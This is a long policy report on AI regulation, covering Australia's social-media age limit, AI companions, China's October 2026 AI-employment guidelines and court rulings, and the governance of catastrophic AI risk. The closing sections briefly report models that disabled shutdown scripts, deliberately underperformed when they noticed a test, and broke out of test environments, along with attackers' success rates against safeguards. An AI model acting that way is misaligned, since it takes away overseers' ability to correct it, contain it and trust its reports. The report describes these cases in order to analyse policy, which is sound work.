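Companies that barely enforce a law can improve once the regulator puts more pressure on them. In March the Australian regulator, eSafety, began focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty, it has to persuade a court that a company did not take reasonable steps to keep children out. eSafety explains that this means examining which steps were available, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost. The process protects companies from arbitrary punishment, but a year after the law took effect, the regulator had still not fined any platform for letting children keep their accounts.

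TikTok received the first fine, of A$364,000, on 9 December 2026 for allegedly withholding documents from an investigation. The maximum fine for companies that break the age limit itself was A$49.5 million in July, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), and is now A$109.2 million, according to AAP.

The minister responsible says tougher penalties have made companies lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it had removed access to 1.5 million profiles by the end of November. Both statements concern accounts, but another survey the regulator planned for November and December 2026 should show whether children's use has fallen too.

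Parliament has also passed a "digital duty of care" that will apply from November 2027. Companies will have to protect children from content that glorifies extremism, crime or eating disorders, and let users turn off feeds chosen by an algorithm. Jarman calls this a better formula than the age limit. But the option to turn off these feeds does little for users who like them, and two of the teenagers AAP interviewed said they would probably leave the algorithm on because it shows them clothes, recipes and funny videos.

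### What carries over to AI companions

The evidence from the three countries is uneven, and only Australia's evaluation followed the same children from before a limit to after it.

| Country | Compliance by companies | Time spent | Displacement | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (games) | Tencent reports complying; small developers may not | No fall in total play; effect on minors unknown | Probably some use of adults' accounts and smaller games | Unknown |
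| South Korea (games at night) | Unclear | No fall in children's own reports | Phone games were largely outside the ban | No good evidence of an improvement |
| Australia (social media) | Millions of accounts closed, but many children faced no age check | No change in frequency after three months | More messaging and gaming; no more use of AI chatbots | No change after three months |

Age checks are likely to fail on companion apps for the same reasons, and the consequences could be worse. A child who evades a gaming limit gets more hours of the same game, but one who passes as an adult on a Chinese companion app can have a virtual partner and avoids the minor mode's time limits and parental controls. This would leave the children who try hardest to get in with the least protection. Australian parents also became less aware of their children's social media use, and a parent who thinks the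 law has dealt with companion apps may stop asking about them.

Teenagers have less reason to borrow a parent's account for an AI companion than for a game, because the parent might read the conversations. But a teenager could still open a new account with the parent's ID.

The two-hour reminder is much weaker than the gaming limits because users of AI companions can ignore it, while game companies have to end a minor's session. The gaming evidence can't show how adults respond to reminders, but if compulsory limits have no proven effect on children's play, there is little reason to expect much from a reminder.

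Displacement may be harder to prevent with AI companions. Someone who loses a companion can ask a general chatbot to play the same character, whereas a child who loses a game has to find another one. China's rules cover general chatbots used this way, but the company would first have to notice the use. If it checked everyone's age to be safe, people would have to identify themselves even for routine tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet. No company would be able to check the age of someone running an open-weight model at home. The steady use of AI chatbots in Australia is only slightly reassuring, because most children kept their social media and did not need a substitute.

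Teenagers use Instagram partly because their friends do, so each friend who leaves makes it easier for the others to leave. In Australia, the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, even though few had left. An AI companion is just as appealing when no one else uses it, so a ban that got only some children to quit would not make quitting easier for the rest. However, a child who gives up a companion doesn't lose touch with classmates.

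The evidence that reducing use would help is stronger for AI companions than for games. In the French trial, a daily personal conversation with AI made adults lonelier, whereas researchers still disagree about whether long hours of play do any harm. A limit that actually reduced emotional conversations with AI might therefore improve wellbeing, though the trial did not include children.

China could also avoid the main weakness of the gaming research, which was that Unity's records lacked users' ages and hours of use. Companion providers must already include both in the security assessments they submit. If regulators let independent researchers analyse this data with users' identities removed, the researchers could find out within a year or two whether minors were spending less time with companions. They would still need surveys to learn whether those minors had moved to general chatbots.

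## Can a government manage AI's effect on jobs?

China's government requires much less of employers who replace staff with AI than of game companies, which must cut off young players at 9 p.m. Until recently, few of its advisers considered AI's effect on jobs urgent.

China's state-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, yet the country's output per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people ended up with better work than their parents. Officials could reasonably expect AI to follow the same pattern.

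### From a taxi dispute to the State Council

In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter about its shrinking income. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, but readers seized on the accusation that technology firms were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, because Baidu had begun running driverless taxis in the city. About two weeks later one of the robotaxis hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't seriously hurt, but the argument over drivers' livelihoods became one of the biggest topics on Chinese social media.

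Several influential policy advisers told Sheehan that this episode changed how officials thought about AI and jobs. That seems a large effect for one letter and a minor accident. Sheehan also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working, but he could find no record of it. If it happened, the officials' reaction makes more sense, because collective action over money alarms the Party more than almost anything else.

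Sheehan has twice asked roughly a dozen people who advise the government and companies on AI to rank seven risks by how much they worry about them over the coming decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when jobs came almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen people can't represent a whole policy community, but official documents also show growing concern about jobs. In January 2026 the human resources ministry promised policies on AI and employment, and in March the government's new five-year plan briefly repeated the promise. A five-year employment plan followed in June, with the minimum goal of avoiding large-scale unemployment.

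### The October guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. They set out 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua. Many of the tasks aim to create jobs rather than protect existing ones, for example by moving data labelling to inland provinces, recognising new occupations such as "AI trainer", and supporting start-ups.

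The protective tasks sensibly begin by having officials promote AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and control the scope, strength and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. A robot that inspects mine tunnels, for example, does a job few people want. The State Council also asks companies that adopt AI on a large scale to give affected workers advance notice and help them move to other jobs, under what it calls an "unemployment buffer period".

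The guidelines don't necessarily require all of this. They are an instruction to provincial governments and ministries, not a law, and some parts of the full text are worded much more firmly than others.

| Measure | How firm it is | Money attached |
|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment of AI projects that could cause large job losses, in fields where companies need official permission to operate | Officials are to carry it out when they review the project; no stated consequence if the risk is high | None stated |
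| Job-risk assessment in other fields | "In light of actual conditions" | None stated |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | General instruction, with no threshold | None stated |
| Advance notice and buffer period | Companies are "encouraged to explore" it; no minimum length | None stated |
| Unemployment benefit | Full and prompt payment to those already eligible | Existing insurance |
| Survey of AI's effects on jobs | To be carried out; no date | None stated |

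The first row comes closest to a new obligation, and it falls mainly on officials. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, see an attempt to act before layoffs rather than after them. But a reviewer who finds that a project will eliminate 5,000 jobs can still approve it. The two investment funds the State Council names are meant to back AI companies, and it doesn't say who would pay a worker's wages during a buffer period. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) notes that local governments are to adapt the measures to local conditions, which leaves a poor province free to do very little.

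Assessors will also need to decide how much displacement is too much. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, suggests regulating job losses that bring no corresponding benefit to society. That is close to what the American supporters of pro-worker AI want, and officials would find it just as hard to apply.

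China already had a funded scheme to discourage layoffs. Under the scheme, which three government bodies renewed in 2025, employers that lay off few people can reclaim part of the previous year's unemployment insurance contributions, up to 30% for large companies and 60% for smaller ones. The incentive is weak. A smaller company with 100 employees who each earn 100,000 yuan a year, contributing 1% of pay, can reclaim at most 60,000 yuan. It qualifies if its layoff rate stays below the government's target for national unemployment, about 5.5%, so it can dismiss five people and still get the refund. If it dismisses a sixth, it loses the 60,000 yuan once but saves 100,000 yuan in pay every year.

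### What the courts have decided

Chinese judges have so far done more for displaced workers than the guidelines have. Their rulings depend on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract, with severance pay, if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that nobody can carry it out and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Employers have argued that AI is such a change.

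An arbitrator in Beijing rejected the argument in a case involving a mapping company, publicised in December 2025. Xinhua explained the reasoning in a commentary that Sheehan translates. The change must be unforeseeable and outside the parties' control, but a company chooses to adopt AI, so it should bear the risks of that choice and not pass them on to its staff.

In the best-known case, from Hangzhou, a worker named Zhou checked the accuracy of a language model's answers until an AI system took over the task. His employer offered him a lower post with a 40% pay cut and dismissed him when he refused. A district court and then the city's intermediate court found the dismissal unlawful (CGTN, 2026). *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) quotes the intermediate court's statement that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty, and that the contract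 had not become impossible to perform. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan. The case also bears on the State Council's hopes for new occupations, because the work Zhou lost to AI, checking a model's output, was itself created by AI.

Whether a company may dismiss a worker because of AI depends on the circumstances, according to Guangzhou judge Chen Shiyuan, although some headlines suggested that it never may. In June 2026, 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* reported on a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer had abolished his post after bringing in AI drawing tools. Chen said that courts must consider the industry and job, and ask whether the replacement was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should also ask whether the job's function has permanently disappeared, and whether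 training or a transfer could have saved the contract. Wei's employer still needed designers for more complex projects and could not prove that it had offered him that work.

Other employers could in principle pass Chen's test, and decision-makers don't all apply it the same way. 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports that an arbitration panel had first sided with Wei's employer.

Employers also have other legal ways to cut jobs. Article 41 allows layoffs of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce, and "major technological innovation" is one of the accepted grounds if the company has tried changing contracts first. The company must consult the union or staff and report its plan to the labour authorities. It can also let a fixed-term contract expire. The reasoning also doesn't protect a Wuhan taxi driver whose passengers have switched to robotaxis, because nobody has dismissed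 him.

Even when a worker wins in court, the dismissal may only become somewhat more expensive for the company. Wei had already received about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice, and the court added about 35,000. If 8,000 yuan was roughly his monthly pay, the extra award was four to five months' wages. A company whose software could do his job would save that much in wages within half a year. Workers may ask for their jobs back instead of money, but few would enjoy returning to an employer they had just sued.

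### Fewer layoffs, less hiring

Other countries have long protected workers against dismissal, and economists have studied the effects closely. In 1990, Italy raised the cost of unfair dismissal for companies with fewer than 15 employees but not for larger ones. Kugler and Pica (2008) compared the two groups and found that departures from the small companies fell by about 15%, but hiring also fell by about 13%, and total employment hardly changed.

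American state courts unintentionally ran a similar experiment when they adopted exceptions to the rule that employers can dismiss anyone at will. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) estimated that the exception for implied promises of job security lowered employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. In the short run, job losses were greatest among women, younger workers and less skilled workers. The two other main exceptions had no clear effect, which suggests that the effect of a rule depends on its details.

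Making it harder to dismiss workers may encourage automation. Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that American manufacturers used more capital per worker after courts made dismissals harder. A company that can't easily dismiss people may prefer to buy a machine instead of hiring. The researchers call their results tentative, partly because employment also grew strongly in the same period.

None of these studies is about AI or China, where labour law was already stricter on paper than in the United States. But they all find that some of what people with jobs gain from such rules is lost by people looking for work. This is the main objection to relying on the courts in China, where youth unemployment is high.

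### What AI has done to employment so far

The objection gets stronger if AI mainly reduces hiring, and the best evidence suggests it does. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% compared with less exposed work at the same companies. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain some of the difference.

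Economists at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. But young people were about 14% less likely than before to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Anthropic sells AI, so readers may want to give more weight to the payroll study.

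Total employment has changed much less. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their company over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official pay records and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on earnings or hours after two years.

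These studies measure the effects of models much weaker than those on sale in December 2026, and companies take time to reorganise. A small effect up to early 2026 is therefore little evidence of how large the effect will be in 2028, but it means governments have had some time to prepare.

The figures available for China are less useful. Xinhua reports that new AI-related job advertisements on the recruitment platform Maimai rose by 789% between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Without the starting number, that could mean thousands of jobs or millions, and a laid-off clerk is unlikely to become an AI engineer. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI in some form. Another official figure is 10.52 million new urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026. This is the number of people who started work minus those who retired or died.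 It doesn't subtract people who were laid off, so it could be high even during a wave of layoffs.

Earlier automation gives more grounds for concern. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in local exposure to industrial robots lowered employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. Less educated workers bore most of these losses, which occurred even though China's economy was growing. Workers with greater exposure took more technical training, and more of them retired early.

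Court victories for workers displaced by AI have not calmed people who are about to look for work, and such rulings cannot protect someone who has not yet been hired. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who had used chatbots throughout her studies but was still frightened by what she saw AI do during an internship at a start-up. She posted online, "Will I be replaced by AI?"

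### What Xi's view of welfare rules out

A government could let companies automate while it supports the people who lose out. Xi Jinping has narrowed that option in China by speaking against generous welfare. He said in a 2021 speech that such welfare had created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes" in some Latin American countries, and in 2022 the Party journal *Seeking Truth* published his warning against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

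As long as he holds that view, China is very unlikely to adopt a universal basic income or generous unemployment benefits with no time limit. In March 2026 the *People's Daily* described lifelong learning and other education schemes as a safety net for workers. Sheehan points out that none of these schemes gives workers money.

Part of his objection concerns governments that promise more than they can afford, and that part doesn't rule out insurance that workers have paid for. The October guidelines encourage gig workers to join the main urban pension scheme, and promise to expand a trial of injury insurance for them. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, the economist Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes further, recommending reform of both social welfare and household registration, the system that ties many public services to the place where a person is registered.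 A migrant worker who loses a factory job in Shenzhen may have little claim on the city's services, even after a training course.

### Retraining, wage insurance and a tax on robots

Because the leadership dislikes handouts, much depends on retraining. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes around the world. Training raised participants' chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year and by 6 to 7 points later. Training therefore helps, but most participants would have had the same outcome without it.

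Results vary widely around the average. In one of the biggest American trials, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) assigned about 35,000 jobseekers at random to different levels of help. Those offered government-funded training on top of personal job counselling earned no more over the next 30 months than those offered counselling alone, although some of the second group found training elsewhere. By contrast, earnings rose by 12% to 34% in trials reviewed by Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) of programmes that screen applicants carefully and train them for particular industries with vacancies.

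The guidelines tell local governments to match training to demand in the AI sector, which is similar to what the better programmes do. Those programmes' screening would be harder to copy, because a province trying to prevent mass unemployment can't turn away the people least likely to succeed. Skills also go out of date. Hyman (2018) found that retraining and support for Americans who had lost jobs to foreign trade raised their earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that time, and it could disappear sooner with AI.

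Wage insurance is better supported by evidence than most retraining and costs less. When people take a new job at lower pay, it covers part of the difference for a limited time. An American scheme covered half the loss, up to $10,000 over two years, for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the next two years and earned about 26% more over four years. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

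Wage insurance could suit China unusually well, because it pays only people who work and so avoids Xi's complaint about idleness. The October guidelines don't include it. It can't help people who find no new job. The American scheme covered few people in a large labour market, and wage insurance would help much less if AI were cutting wages across whole occupations at once.

From 2018, South Korea tried to slow the purchase of machines by cutting its tax credit for automation equipment, which had ranged from 3% to 7%, by up to 2 percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it was a milder measure than taxing machines and workers equally. It raised the effective price of a machine by about 2% at most. The International Federation of Robotics counted 710 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023. Robot use might have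 grown faster with the full credit, but such a small change was unlikely to save many jobs.

### When delay helps

Sheehan guesses that Chinese officials see the barriers to dismissing workers as a way to slow the transition and gain time. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls such policies "brakes" and makes them one of four parts of an American strategy. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens to jobs elsewhere in the economy.

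Suppose AI makes 1,000 clerks in one city redundant, and other employers there can hire 100 of them a month. If the clerks' companies dismiss everyone at once, 1,000 people are out of work in the first month, 900 in the second, and so on, for a total of 5,500 months of unemployment. If the companies dismiss 100 a month instead, each clerk is out of work for one month and the total is 1,000. The companies pay 4,500 extra months of wages, but most of that is a transfer to the clerks rather than a waste, since the clerks would otherwise have been idle.

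If other employers can hire only 20 clerks a month, delaying the layoffs gives the clerks a few more months of pay, but the city will still have 800 of them out of work after ten months.

Cai (2025) warns in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* that AI may create jobs later than it destroys them, and may also create fewer. Delay addresses the first problem well but the second poorly. Yicai Global reports that at a 2026 conference he called AI's effect on employment highly uncertain and urged the government to build up labour-intensive services before jobs are lost. That would raise the number of clerks the city could take on each month, which is what makes the delay useful.

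Delay does more harm when the clerks could have moved quickly to better work, or when the AI would have made something important cheaper, such as medical care. A company that delays can also lose customers, and a software company in Hangzhou has less protection against this than a Chinese manufacturer. Sheehan suggests that Chinese manufacturers could keep surplus workers more easily than they could 25 years ago, because the world now depends on their supply chains.

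Advance notice, which the State Council has encouraged but not required, avoids some of these problems. A clerk who knows in March that the job will end in June can look for another one while still being paid, and the company can still automate in June. Requiring a few months' notice therefore seems better than asking judges to decide, case by case, whether AI was foreseeable.

### Evidence that the guidelines work

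Officials could answer most of the open questions with the survey of AI's effects that the State Council has ordered, if they design it well. The survey is supposed to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills changes. Social insurance records could also show when each worker left one employer and joined the next, and at what pay.

Because provinces have so much freedom, some will probably introduce compulsory notice periods and others won't. Researchers could compare similar workers in the two groups before and after the rules take effect. If the policy works, people displaced by AI should spend less time unemployed in the provinces that require notice, and earn closer to their old wage a year later. Fewer layoffs alone would be weak evidence of success, since the Italian reform also reduced layoffs. Researchers should also check whether companies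 in the stricter provinces hired fewer graduates for the same kinds of work. If hiring fell as much as layoffs did, the policy would only have shifted the losses from existing employees to new graduates.

The simplest test of the job-risk assessments is to count the projects that officials changed, delayed or refused because of them. If the count is still zero after two years, the assessments are a formality.

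Outsiders can check this only if the government publishes the results, and its record of doing so is poor. As youth unemployment climbed in mid-2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months, then resumed with a version that excluded students.

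## Can one system of rules cover both everyday and catastrophic harms?

A single law can cover both everyday and catastrophic harms, as one EU law already does, but it is much harder for the same officials to enforce both kinds of rules well. China's government needs records on millions of workers to find out whether its employment guidelines work, while testing whether a new AI model could help someone shut down a power grid requires a few dozen specialists and access to the model before its release. So far, nearly all of China's binding AI rules concern everyday harms and political content.

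### What a regulator needs for each kind of harm

Suppose an AI companion app hosts 100 million conversations a month, and a regulator reads a random sample of 10,000. If the companion pressures users to stay in 1% of conversations, the sample will include about 100 examples. But if only one conversation helps someone design a pathogen, the regulator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading it.

To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the regulator has to test the model itself. Biologists can try to get dangerous instructions out of it before the public does, and a small team can finish within weeks. Other tests examine what a model does when it acts alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested whether AI agents could copy themselves when computing resources were scarce, and whether they drifted into unsafe behaviour as they added to their own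 memories and tools.

None of this would show whether an AI companion makes people lonely. A regulator studying that question needs surveys that follow users for months, and staff who understand psychology and statistics rather than virology and hacking.

A safeguard that is good enough for everyday harms may also be useless against catastrophic ones. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, each one succeeds about 7% of the time. A filter that stopped the other 93% would remove most of the harm if it were blocking an AI companion's guilt-tripping messages. But an attacker can keep trying, and after 50 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 97%.

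### China's frameworks and commitments

TC260, the committee that writes China's AI standards, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that the first version dealt with flaws in AI and dangers in its use, and that the second added wider effects on employment and ethics. The second version, released as 2.0 in September 2025, also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that version 2.0 wasn't binding but could preview future standards and possibly regulations.

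Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 and treats loss of control as a present concern. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of isolated test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. The same document lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of companion robots.

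TC260's grading scheme could cover both everyday and catastrophic harms. Officials are to grade a system by where it is used, how intelligent it is, and how many people use it. A simple AI companion with 50 million users could therefore rank high, as could a highly capable model with only 500. But the committee also calls innovation the "first priority", so a high grade won't necessarily stop a release.

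Wen describes the framework as guidance rather than mandatory law, but adds that regulators can measure companies against it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another specialist describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, concedes in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components, and weak safeguards. These gaps are serious because spot checks are of little use without reliable tests.

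China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions based at Tsinghua University. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and that its main work was talking to foreigners. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international body will take over that role.

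Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. These closely resemble the promises that AI developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that year. Companies repeated the Chinese commitments in slightly stronger terms in 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had kept them by then. Thirteen companies signed a further set of commitments, on AI agents, in February 2026.

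Legal scholars want to turn some of this into law. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that two groups have been drafting model AI laws, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one at the China University of Political Science and Law. The Academy group now wants developers of foundation models, the general models that other products run on, to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. Both groups are influential, but neither draft is a government bill. The government has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws, and an earlier issue of the newsletter notes that one such revision placed no new duties on AI developers.

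| Measure | Legal status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Binding; the CAC can fine companies and stop services | Dependence, children, users in crisis |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary | Broad range of risks |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary, though regulators may measure companies against it | Broad range, with more on agents and loss of control |
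| CnAISDA, February 2025 | No power over companies | International discussion of AI safety |
| Company commitments, 2024 to 2026 | Voluntary | Frontier and agent safety |
| Scholars' model AI laws | Proposals without legal force | Several, including catastrophic risk |
| Registration of some technology transfers, October 2026 | Binding | Technology leaving China |
| Revised export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft; binding if adopted | Technology leaving China |

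Chinese law requires companies to remind adults to check the time after two hours of use, but companies are only advised to test whether a model can deceive its evaluators before releasing it.

### The export controls of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies cannot export, or can export only with permission. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that a requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect the same day. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

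The controls would cover a model that a company installs on servers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of the same model through a website, an app or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). This boundary also makes sense for safety, because a company keeps control of a model only while it runs the model itself.

However, Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the aims are national security and keeping core technology in the country, so safety is not the main purpose. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Neither prohibition depends on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

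The controls were created for trade policy, but they could still become useful against catastrophic harm. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of open models but isn't doing so. Once companies have to register before an open release, officials could add a test for dangerous abilities to the registration.

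### What risk monitoring has found

The best regular measurements come from Concordia AI, whose platform compares models from 15 leading developers worldwide. Its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, scored models out of 100. On safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models scored above 80 on every test. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty matters for loss of control because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or actions.

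In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so a change of method may account for part of that rise.

The May finding may mean that experience with China's content rules helps developers prevent misuse but not loss of control. To comply with those rules, a developer trains its model to recognise and decline forbidden requests. The same technique helps a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. It helps much less with a model that hides its abilities from testers or gives itself access to systems nobody told it to use, because no forbidden request appears in the conversation. This is only a plausible reading of the finding, since Concordia's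 figures include American companies that China doesn't regulate.

Western companies do poorly on loss of control as well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, the weakest area across the industry. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. China and the United States share a weakness in relying on voluntary commitments, which have been fragile in both countries.

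Chinese institutions have also disagreed about how much loss of control matters. Before Xi's speech in July 2026, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### Why open-weight release limits later control

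A company that hosts a model can read suspicious requests, ban a user, repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over copies that others run. TC260's Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

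On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running the model would take at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have that much hardware at home, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent it.

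Open weights matter much less for everyday harms. Most people who want an AI companion use an app, and the CAC can order the app's owner to change it even if the underlying model is free to download. A few thousand enthusiasts who run their own companions will escape the rules, but average loneliness will hardly change. By contrast, one person who escapes the rules may be enough to carry out a biological attack. A government can therefore regulate companions after release and still achieve most of its aims, but its main opportunity to regulate dangerous models comes before their weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points.

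China has strong reasons to keep releasing models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release attracts investors and talented staff, and suits companies with too few chips to serve many users themselves. It also wins goodwill abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release expands China's chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. A minister would have to weigh these regular gains against a disaster that may never happen.

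The compromise under discussion is to grade models before release. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, propose three levels in a paper summarised by AI Safety in China. The top level is for highly capable models that would pose a serious threat if misused. They also want a permanent centre to assess open models, because China has no adequate way to judge their risks or track where they spread. They wrote before Kimi K3, and thought open models did not yet urgently need regulation but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. By September 2026, Concordia AI had reported a staged release of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so some developers may be moving in this direction without being ordered to.

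### One law in Europe, two in California

The EU's AI Act has covered both kinds of harm from the start. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's age, disability or poverty, to change their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

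In the EU, national authorities enforce the ban on manipulation, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the models, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for manipulation and 3% for neglecting systemic risk. The higher fine for manipulation is hard to justify by the size of the harms, though it may reflect that a forbidden practice is much easier to define than an adequate precaution.

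The ban on manipulation may do little about isolation, because an authority would have to show significant harm, and an AI companion that made millions of people slightly lonelier might not meet that standard. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the dates for the ban or the systemic-risk duties.

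The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties for models with systemic risk. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Everyday and catastrophic harms overlap most in manipulation, because a model that can keep a lonely user talking may also be able to persuade an engineer to hand over a password. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, has drafted a sample safety framework that draws on both the EU code and California's law, so developers need not write a separate one for each government.

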